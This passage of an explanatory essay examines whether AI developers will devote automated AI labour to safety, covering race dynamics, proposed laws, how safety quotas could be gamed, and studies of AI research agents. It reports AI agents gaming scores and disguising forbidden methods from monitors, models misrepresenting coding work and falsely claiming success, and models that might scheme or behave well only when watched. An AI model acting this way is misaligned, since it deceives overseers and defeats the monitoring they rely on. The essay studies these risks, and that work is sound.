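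Some of the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus describe the failure that Cotra expects. The company said that, with its models contributing to its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted by Boston 25 News. It also warned that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures. These warnings are not forecasts, and companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before selling shares, as Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, pointed out to CBS News.

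Shareholders can't order Anthropic to speed up, because its founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, thezvi explains. The company also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. But investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive to raise the rest of the money it has promised to spend. So far they have tolerated a small delay. The shares rose about 7% the morning Anthropic's six-week training delay made headlines, according to the blog Tech Trenches, though an index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Spending a year with 30% of the company's AI labour on safety would test investors' tolerance much more.

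Even if a company's leaders and investors agreed to redirect its AI labour, the company might move too slowly, since large corporations are bad at sudden change. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that staff might debate the shift until it was too late, especially if they hadn't planned for it. Cotra had seen a similar problem at Open Philanthropy, where a grant proposal usually started with a fairly junior employee and could pass through up to four layers of approval. She doubted that anyone would trust such a process to put a billion dollars into one kind of automated research, and didn't know what would replace it.

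AI companies are used to spending billions quickly, but mainly on training runs and data centres, for which they already have teams and plans. If thousands of extra AI researchers become available and no safety team has work ready for them, managers will probably assign them to capabilities teams that do, even if no one has decided against safety.

Cotra also worries about companies that use AI labour to gain power. A company well ahead of its rivals could keep its best systems to itself and use them to build better ones, and it might then have enough power to challenge a government. She called this a very evil strategy, but did not rule it out. Close competition and impatient investors make it harder, because the company would lose sales while hiding its best models. But the same pressures push the company to put its AI labour into products that people will buy now, so they don't help safety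 much.

### Longer leads and restraint that depends on rivals

Leads are sometimes longer than a month. Amodei says that Anthropic had a lead of several months when it held back Mythos, and in the example above a lead of that size would allow a good deal of safety work. Leads may also grow. Cotra noted that when a company's growth keeps accelerating, say from 2% to 4% and then 8%, whoever reaches each stage first pulls further ahead. She is much less sure about the size of leads later in crunch time than at its start.

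A long lead helps only if the company uses it to work on safety. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader does so because it gains nothing from taking risks once it is sure to win. A real company in that position can still gain money, power or a longer lead by keeping AI labour on capabilities. A long lead makes it harder for a company to justify neglecting safety by pointing to a close rival, but does not guarantee that it will move AI labour to safety.

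Companies might also hold back if they expect their rivals to do so. Theorists disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster would be enough to produce this mutual restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be. Each compares moving first with letting its rival move first. If the same catastrophe threatens both players either way, only the advantage of being first affects their choice. This challenges the hope that companies will slow down once the danger is great enough. But the reasoning fails if one company's restraint lowers the total danger or leads its rival to hold back too.

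*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that keep adjusting how fast they develop AI and can respond to each other. Risk begins when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Equally advanced firms can both pause if they are only slightly past that point, but they race if they are far past it. Pausing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, when safety research moves faster and when the firms care more about future profits. Yet racing remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. If real companies behave like this, they should agree to hold back before their models get far ahead of their safety methods.

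People often race in laboratory experiments too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better. Participants often chose the unsafe option even in the treatment where it was riskiest for them. Those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead, and after both players had chosen the unsafe option, they were more likely to choose it again. The result suggests a careful leader may have to worry about what a trailing rival will do to catch up, though companies have lawyers, boards and more time to think than participants in a game.

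Anthropic has offered this kind of conditional restraint. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 it supported a pause in AI development if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions. Such an offer can make it easier for others to agree, so Tech Trenches was too quick to dismiss it as "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse. But any company that must take part could prevent the pause, and a direct agreement between companies on how much compute to devote to safety could break antitrust law.

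Companies would also need to check that their rivals were keeping to the agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes in its survey of race models that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. How a company divides its AI labour is easier to hide than what its models can do. Customers can test a new model when it comes out, but neither they nor rivals can tell how many AI agents worked on alignment while the company was building it. The company also decides which work to count as safety.

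## The case for binding rules, and whether they could be enforced

If developers limit safety work because of competition, a law or agreement that covers all of them would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of doing more. In the earlier example, the leading lab kept its lead when its rival moved the same share of labour to safety. So even a company that sincerely cares about safety may need a rule that makes its rivals match its safety work.

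Events in the autumn of 2026 gave this argument some support. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", and said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model in November. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

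How strongly a rule must be enforced depends on what the companies want. If every company would hold back as long as the others did, they mainly need reliable information about each other, and a voluntary agreement with good inspection might be enough. If even one would rather race while the others hold back, only a penalty larger than what it would gain by racing will stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI both talk as though they would hold back if others did, but a company that planned to break an agreement would probably talk the same way. Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aviation and medicines, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

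### What each proposal would bind

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in the journal *Science* for major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. That is more than five times the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for a week in July 2026, although budgets and compute are different measures. The call had no legal force, and the main proposals of late 2026 set no such share.

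In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down and "make wise use of the time we gain". His five principles from November are more specific. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, they would apply only to frontier companies. A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national-security risks. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or internal use.

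Amodei's proposed speed limit comes closest to redirecting AI labour by law. For an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, a developer could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to advance its next frontier models. However, the rule would not require the developer to do any safety work with the new model. The developer could use its chips to serve customers while its older models continued capabilities research.

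Amodei also mentions a law capping the computing power companies devote to capabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). That would be close to a required safety share. He would rather forbid companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, and let an agency set the thresholds.

Pachocki made a related proposal on 22 November, based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. Lower scores are better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that on OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically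 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the later model about 47%. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, a probability of about 50%, and says OpenAI does not know what they will be.

He wants developers to commit to common limits that they will not cross until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a successor to reading models' written reasoning. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Such a limit leaves a company free to divide its labour as it likes, but once the company reaches the limit, further work on pretraining gains it nothing until monitoring improves. That could move more labour to safety than a quota would.

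A limit on perplexity could also shift labour to work other than safety. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports one weakness Pachocki acknowledges, which is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company that reached the limit could therefore put its agents on improving reasoning instead of safety, unless the limit also used other measurements, as Pachocki intends. Developers also use different test data, and OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which its rivals don't have, so a regulator would need a common test set and would have to keep it secret. Even so, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes someone at METR who thinks perplexity is a much better guide for pacing than compute, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using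 compute more efficiently.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, broadened the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed people, which could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and the test for the first threshold should be whether people can monitor the system. They argue that shared standards let progress continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. But UA.News notes that they don't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

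The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has the most ambitious proposal. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to keep AI research from accelerating out of control and spend about a decade on alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave four principles: buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. To keep it reversible, the countries would destroy data centres built after the deal if it collapsed, so that nobody could resume the race with far more compute than before. The group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%.

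Kokotajlo also suggests smaller steps, such as a rule that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research. This would slow capabilities work, but safety research also needs research compute. Suppose a company now spends 60% of its compute on research and gives 6% of that to safety, so that safety gets 3.6% of the total. Under the cap, the same split would leave safety with 1.2%. To keep safety at 3.6%, the company would have to give it 18% of research compute. A cap on research should therefore exempt safety work or set a minimum for it, and either would require defining safety work.

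### How to meet a quota without changing the work

Suppose a law requires a developer to put half of its AI labour into alignment and security. The developer has 1,000 AI agents doing research. Sixty do work that anyone would call safety, such as looking for hidden goals in a new model. Another 180 train the company's coding assistant to follow instructions more exactly, 140 look for bugs in code that other agents wrote, and 120 build tests for the next model. The other 500 work on pretraining and chip efficiency.

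Before the law, the company reports a safety share of 6%. Afterwards it reports 50% without changing what any agent does. It now counts the instruction training as alignment, the bug-hunting as security and the new tests as safety evaluation.

The company's claim would be partly true. Alignment work is supposed to make AI do what its users intend, and making a coding assistant better at following instructions does that. Some of the bugs would have let an intruder in. But customers would have paid for nearly all of this work anyway, and it might do nothing about a model that behaves well only while people are watching.

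Sampling the work would be fairly easy because AI agents leave records of their instructions and the code they write, whereas researchers' thoughts and conversations go unrecorded. If an auditor read 400 randomly chosen tasks and could classify each one with confidence, the estimated safety share would usually be within five percentage points of the truth. In the example, though, the share could vary by 44 points depending on how the auditor classifies work that serves both purposes, and reading more tasks would not narrow that range.

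An auditor could count only work that the company would not have done for commercial reasons, but would then have to guess what the company would have done anyway. A regulator might do better to measure every company under one definition for a year and then require the share to rise. Companies could no longer meet the requirement by renaming old projects, though they could still favour new ones that fitted the definition and helped sales. A narrower quota would be harder to game. A company that had to spend 15% on a short list of tasks, such as searching for hidden goals and trying to defeat its own monitors, might do more useful safety work than one that reported 50% under a loose definition. The list would need frequent revision as researchers learned what worked.

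### What someone outside the company could check

Developers could evade each kind of rule in a different way, and most of the evidence would be inside the company.

| Rule | What an outsider could check | What requires inside access | A likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety quota | The total the company reports | What the agents worked on | Relabel existing work |
| Waiting period | The model's release date | When training ended, and which projects used the model | Call a project safety research, or improve models in small steps |
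| Report on internal AI use | Whether the figures fit earlier reports and known spending | Whether they match the company's logs | Leave out what the work was for |
| Embedded evaluator | Whether the company has admitted one, and what the evaluator publishes | Most of the above, if access is real | Restrict access or remove findings before publication |
| Capability threshold | What released models can do | What unreleased models can do | Improve abilities that the threshold does not measure |
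| Cap on research compute | The size and power use of large data centres | How the company divides the compute | Disguise research as customer traffic |

A waiting period looks easier to enforce than a quota. An inspector would need the date training ended and the new model's access records, and could ask about each project that used the model too early. The exemption for safety work would again require deciding what counts as safety work, but only for projects that claimed the exemption. The hardest part may be deciding which models the rule covers. If it applied only to a "much more capable" model, a company could avoid it by training a series of slightly better ones.

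Reporting on internal AI use would take companies little effort and could fill an obvious gap. OpenAI already publishes how much its agents work and in which phase of research, so it could presumably also report the purpose. But thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if they chose to. Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Reports work less well when companies don't want to inform people, which is when a binding rule is supposed to work.

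Someone inside the company would have to check the reports. Six METR researchers have had nearly employee-level access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. That could be enough to sample agents' work or check whether the company observed a waiting period. But the researchers are there at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's November study before publication. Amodei's model is banking supervision, in which examiners work inside banks. Bank supervisors also have legal powers to demand records and order changes. Without such powers, an evaluator couldn't force a company to keep its commitments, even after finding that it had broken them.

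Plan A would make concealment harder by having companies publish nearly everything about how they train models and what runs on their research clusters, while keeping customers' conversations private. Rivals and academics could then judge whether a project was safety work. For an international agreement, Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. It expects the initial verification hardware to cost single-digit billions of dollars and to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Engineers still have to develop and test much of this equipment, including kits that would restrict existing chips to running finished models.

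### Antitrust law

Companies could agree to devote a share of their compute to safety without a law, but US antitrust law is strict about agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. If three developers promised each other to put 30% of their compute into safety, or to delay their next models, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. A statute that imposed the same share on all of them would avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the law.

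Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security risks. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that it would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Developers could then warn each other about a dangerous behaviour, but the exemption does not appear to cover a promise to divide compute in a particular way.

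The senators sought to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill in late November. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver. He may well be right, since the talks appear to concern cooperation on safety and not a general slowdown.

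Companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, because established companies could use a joint slowdown to cut costs and keep out newcomers in the name of safety. Congress could reduce this danger by exempting only published, regulator-approved agreements that expire on a set date and let new companies join. But to approve and police such agreements, a regulator would need much of the expertise required to enforce a law directly.

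### The laws that exist and the bills in Congress

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several US states already require developers to describe and publish their safety practices. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers safety plans and incident reports. Neither law sets the share of staff, compute or AI labour that a company must devote to safety.

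California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned that much about every 15 minutes. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block a model, which would be a far stronger deterrent because Anthropic depends so heavily on its newest models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal penalties. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September, and Trump called it "morally binding". Mint describes it as industry self-regulation with four layers of oversight. Its reported terms include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but they don't require a minimum share of AI labour to go to safety. A company could therefore pass an audit of whether it followed its own procedures while keeping nearly all its AI labour on capabilities.

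The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the bills on frontier safety in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Her outline brings the bill closer to Amodei's position that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", quoted in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

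In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a separate bill that would require safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar renewed the call after Amodei's November essay, and that safety experts argued Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

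Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a veto by Trump would still take up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain. Some incoming committee leaders are resisting a new AI committee that would intrude on their work. States may act sooner, since Democrats won full control of six more of them.

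A law on reporting and audits therefore looks more likely than a safety quota or a mandatory waiting period. It would still help, because a legislature that later wanted to set a quota would need to know how much companies already spend on safety.

### Capture, overreach and China

Critics have said since at least 2025 that Anthropic wants rules to protect its own position. That year David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused it of regulatory capture. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's policy proposals would bring more such accusations. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's senior lobbyists promised to revise the parts on whether federal rules would override state laws. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that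 rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI regulation in public and many of them distrust the industry. That makes capture harder but doesn't prevent it, especially once an agency begins to write detailed standards. Amodei's plan exempts smaller companies, but a company would come under the rules just as it grew large enough to challenge the leaders.

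How much a rule protects incumbents depends on its design. Audits cost roughly the same for every company, so they are hardest on the smallest developers that have to pay for them. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier instead holds back the leader, while a company behind it can use its own best model at once. A capability threshold would let followers catch up with the leaders but prevent anyone from overtaking them. People who worry about incumbents capturing regulation therefore have better grounds to oppose expensive compliance requirements than the waiting period.

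Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. This is a serious problem because an official who can block a company's internal use of its own model could demand political favours, or could misunderstand the evidence and block useful research. Licensed testers, published reasons and appeals to the courts would limit that power. Leaving states free to legislate would stop a weak federal agency from setting the standard for everyone, but would not protect companies from an abusive agency. Governments can also gain power when nobody regulates AI, by making private deals with the leading developers that the public would know even less about.

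Part of this dispute is about how quickly AI will change the world. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who want faster AI often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. People who fear a catastrophe expect everything to change within a few years or even months, and would like it to take ten years. Someone who expects slow progress will see a 90-day wait as needless bureaucracy. Better measurements of how much AI is accelerating research might therefore persuade more opponents than further argument about the proper role of government.

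The objection about China applies even if regulators are honest and competent. Amodei says that US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose an American company finishes two frontier models a year, and each makes its research 20% faster than the last one did. A 90-day wait would set it back about 15 days per model, or a month a year. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the wait would set it back 45 days per model, or three months a year, and a lead of six to 12 months would be gone in two to four years if China did not slow down. The setback therefore grows as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when a speed limit would do the most good.

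Defenders have two main replies. The first is that the United States can slow China by other means. Amodei wants to pair domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. Since 19 November the Commerce Department has required licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The second reply, from Kokotajlo, is that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China as well. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

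Even if China only followed closely behind a slower leader, it could overtake if the leader stopped for long enough, so these replies work better for a wait of a few months than for one of several years. The decade of delay in *AI 2040: Plan A* depends on a verified agreement with China. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international restraint, though less so about regulation, and warns against ruling out extraordinary efforts once AI begins to transform the world. The United States could adopt a modest rule without a treaty, but developers may need a treaty before they can keep most of their AI labour on safety for years without being overtaken.

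## The case that the share of resources is not what decides the outcome

Some people doubt that the share of resources developers spend on safety has much effect on whether AI turns out safe. If they are right, a law that doubled every developer's share would achieve little. Optimists think a small, constant share could be enough, because the labour it provides grows with AI capabilities. Pessimists think even a very large share could fail, because people can't judge research by AI systems they don't yet trust and because some discoveries have to come one after another. They conclude that developers should slow down or stop.

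### A constant share of a growing workforce

Suppose a company has the equivalent of 1,000 human researchers and puts 50 of them (5%) on alignment. AI then expands its research workforce to 100,000. At the same 5%, 5,000 now work on alignment, a hundred times as many as before. This increase doesn't require the company to change its priorities, so it matters less whether competition would let it. Even Cotra's 100 in 100,000, a much smaller share, would be twice the original 50.

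Whether 5,000 is enough depends on how much more alignment work the stronger systems need. Suppose 50 workers were just enough for the old systems. If the new ones need ten times as much work, 0.5% of the workforce will do. If they need 100 times as much, 5% is again just enough. If they need 1,000 times as much, the company has to put half its workforce on alignment.

These figures assume that 5,000 workers get 100 times as much done as 50 did. If output grows only with the square root of labour, they get ten times as much done. A tenfold rise in difficulty would then take all 5,000 workers, the whole 5%, and a hundredfold rise would take 500,000, five times as many as the company has. Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare for each new model. If the 50 workers had a year per model and the 5,000 have three months, the labour available per model has grown only 25-fold.

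There are some reasons to expect alignment to keep up with capabilities. Researchers might find an alignment method that keeps working as systems become more capable, whereas capabilities researchers always have another model to build. Alignment may also gain more from extra labour, since some alignment research is theoretical and needs few chips. But nobody has measured how fast the difficulty of alignment grows, and a 5% share of resources may not be enough even for today's systems. A larger share would still improve the odds of alignment keeping up in most of these cases.

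### How the cost of safety may change

The safety tax is the extra burden of making an AI system aligned. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers to accept this tax and doing research that reduces it. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a single constant sets the tax, whereas Owen Cotton-Barratt lets it rise and fall as systems improve.

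Cotton-Barratt (2024) points out in *Safety tax functions* that some technical problems have a solution that engineers can keep applying with little extra effort. Fire-resistant materials, for example, work even in much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. Other problems grow with the technology, as in computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes for attack. Many problems combine the two, requiring a major solution first and then a smaller amount of work that never ends.

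Cotton-Barratt measures safety and capabilities by what people have invested in each, so the tax is safety investment divided by capabilities investment. A 10% tax means $10 on safety for every $100 on capabilities, so safety gets about 9% of the total. He then imagines a curve showing the tax needed at each level of capability. As long as the curve stays below 10%, a developer that consistently pays 10% is safe. He expects the typical curve to climb to a peak and then settle at a lower level. If people have little idea how hard a problem is, as may be true of AI, keeping risk very low could require a far higher tax than keeping it moderate.

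*AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) tentatively predicts that the extra effort needed to make AI safe will peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, or somewhat better than people at most intellectual work. Systems only about as clever as people would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build up power of their own or run a rival AI lab, and secretly steering a developer's research would be much harder if the developer checked for it. By the time AI far exceeds people, researchers will have had to learn how to align dangerous systems. In between, systems are already dangerous but the methods for aligning them are immature.

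During the middle period, AI might also be much better at capabilities research than at safety research. Capabilities are easier to measure, and good safety work may require philosophical judgement that AI acquires later. Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in any of this and notes that AI could instead be better at safety research.

If Cotton-Barratt is right, a developer could be misled by its own experience. It might find that devoting 5% of its resources to safety was enough for several models in a row, then build one for which 5% was far too little. The share would matter a great deal for a short time, and the developer would have to be able to raise it quickly. He therefore wants more political groundwork now, so that developers can agree to devote a large share to safety later.

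A developer might also be able to confine a high safety tax to part of its work. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, very safe agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent cost 20 times as much as an ordinary one and did 1% of the tasks, total costs would rise by 19%. But the developer would have to know in advance which tasks were dangerous. That seems feasible for most customer requests but harder for research on a successor model, where a flaw in almost any step could matter.

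### What AI labour achieves when there is a score

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how well AI labour turns into research. Both mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, but their results were very different.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known failures in small, openly available models. The failures included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and seeking power. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and an AI monitor read their code to catch shortcuts.

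A method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 60% to 80% on a test, for example, closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

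For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so this kind of work depends on someone first building several good tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 safety researchers, who had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each winning AI method had the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Still, the agents did just as well choosing their own direction as starting from a human idea. Five agents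 could also work for 48 hours for $960, at about $4 an hour each in model fees, while a researcher paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for eight hours.

In a further experiment, closer to what developers plan, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet had been optimising for that audit.

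This is good evidence for the optimists where a failure is known and measurable. A constant share of a growing workforce could produce many fixes of this kind. But extra agents may add less than their number suggests, because they tend to try similar ideas. Of the methods for making models less deferential to users, 98% took the same basic approach. Slow tests could also limit what agents add. The agents could try so many ideas because each took half an hour to train. If a failure showed up only after a day of running, five agents could test only ten ideas in 48 hours. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

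Monitors also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden method from the AI reviewer. None of the winning methods came from cheating. The true rate could be higher, since this counts only the cheating that the monitors caught. These agents were also not trying very hard to hide it.

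### What it achieves when there isn't

Much alignment research has no score for an agent to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research of that kind. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave each question to an agent, and asked people who had written the original papers to grade the results. One question, about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, is close to alignment work. The other was how to detect changes in the data fed to a model that makes predictions from tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and web access.

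The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly all their own technical problems. Their early ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly found the drafts inadequate and raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new approach.

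Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money would have changed the results much. This supports the pessimists, because these agents failed for lack of judgement rather than lack of resources. More computation at each step did help, since earlier trials without extended reasoning had produced worse papers. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, even though it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

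Two papers are a small sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclosed this. They could not test Anthropic's Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Later models may do better, so the study is stronger evidence about the middle of 2026 than about what AI will be able to do in crunch time.

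Since both studies used Opus 4.8, the difference in results probably comes in large part from whether the agents had a score to improve. That matters for the constant-share argument even if open questions make up a small part of alignment. Suppose a tenth of the work of aligning a new model is open-ended and only people can do it. However many agents do the rest, the whole job can go at most ten times faster. A hundredfold increase in alignment labour would then produce far less than a hundredfold increase in progress.

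### Judging research by systems people don't trust

AI may soon get better at open-ended research, but people would still have to decide whether to believe the results. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that those decisions could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as predicting from a model's behaviour in tests how it will behave when it has real power.

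Developers train AI on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that reveals a scheming test to the model being tested by the way it names a file. They report that models already misrepresent their work on impossible coding tasks, with Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claiming success in 29% of cases.

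Correct results can also mislead a developer that wrongly treats them as independent evidence. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that its new model is scheming at 50%. It then receives ten reassuring papers, each of which would be twice as likely to come out that way if the model were safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. Agents with the same weights and training are especially likely to share assumptions.

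A larger safety share could make this worse by producing more research than people can read. If 5,000 AI workers each wrote a paper a week and 50 people could each check two a week, 98% of the papers would go unchecked. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes, but a developer might deploy a dangerous system before later alignment work did so.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, makes a more basic objection in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*. He argues that people who hand the problem to AI are like a client who doesn't know what to ask an expert for or what is possible, and that a better expert doesn't fix the client's ignorance. One reply is that alignment researchers know more than most clients because they have worked on the problem themselves. If they could solve it given much more time, they might also solve it with the help of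 many AI systems about as capable as they are. This reply is weaker if today's researchers are taking the wrong approach, since AI would help them pursue it further.

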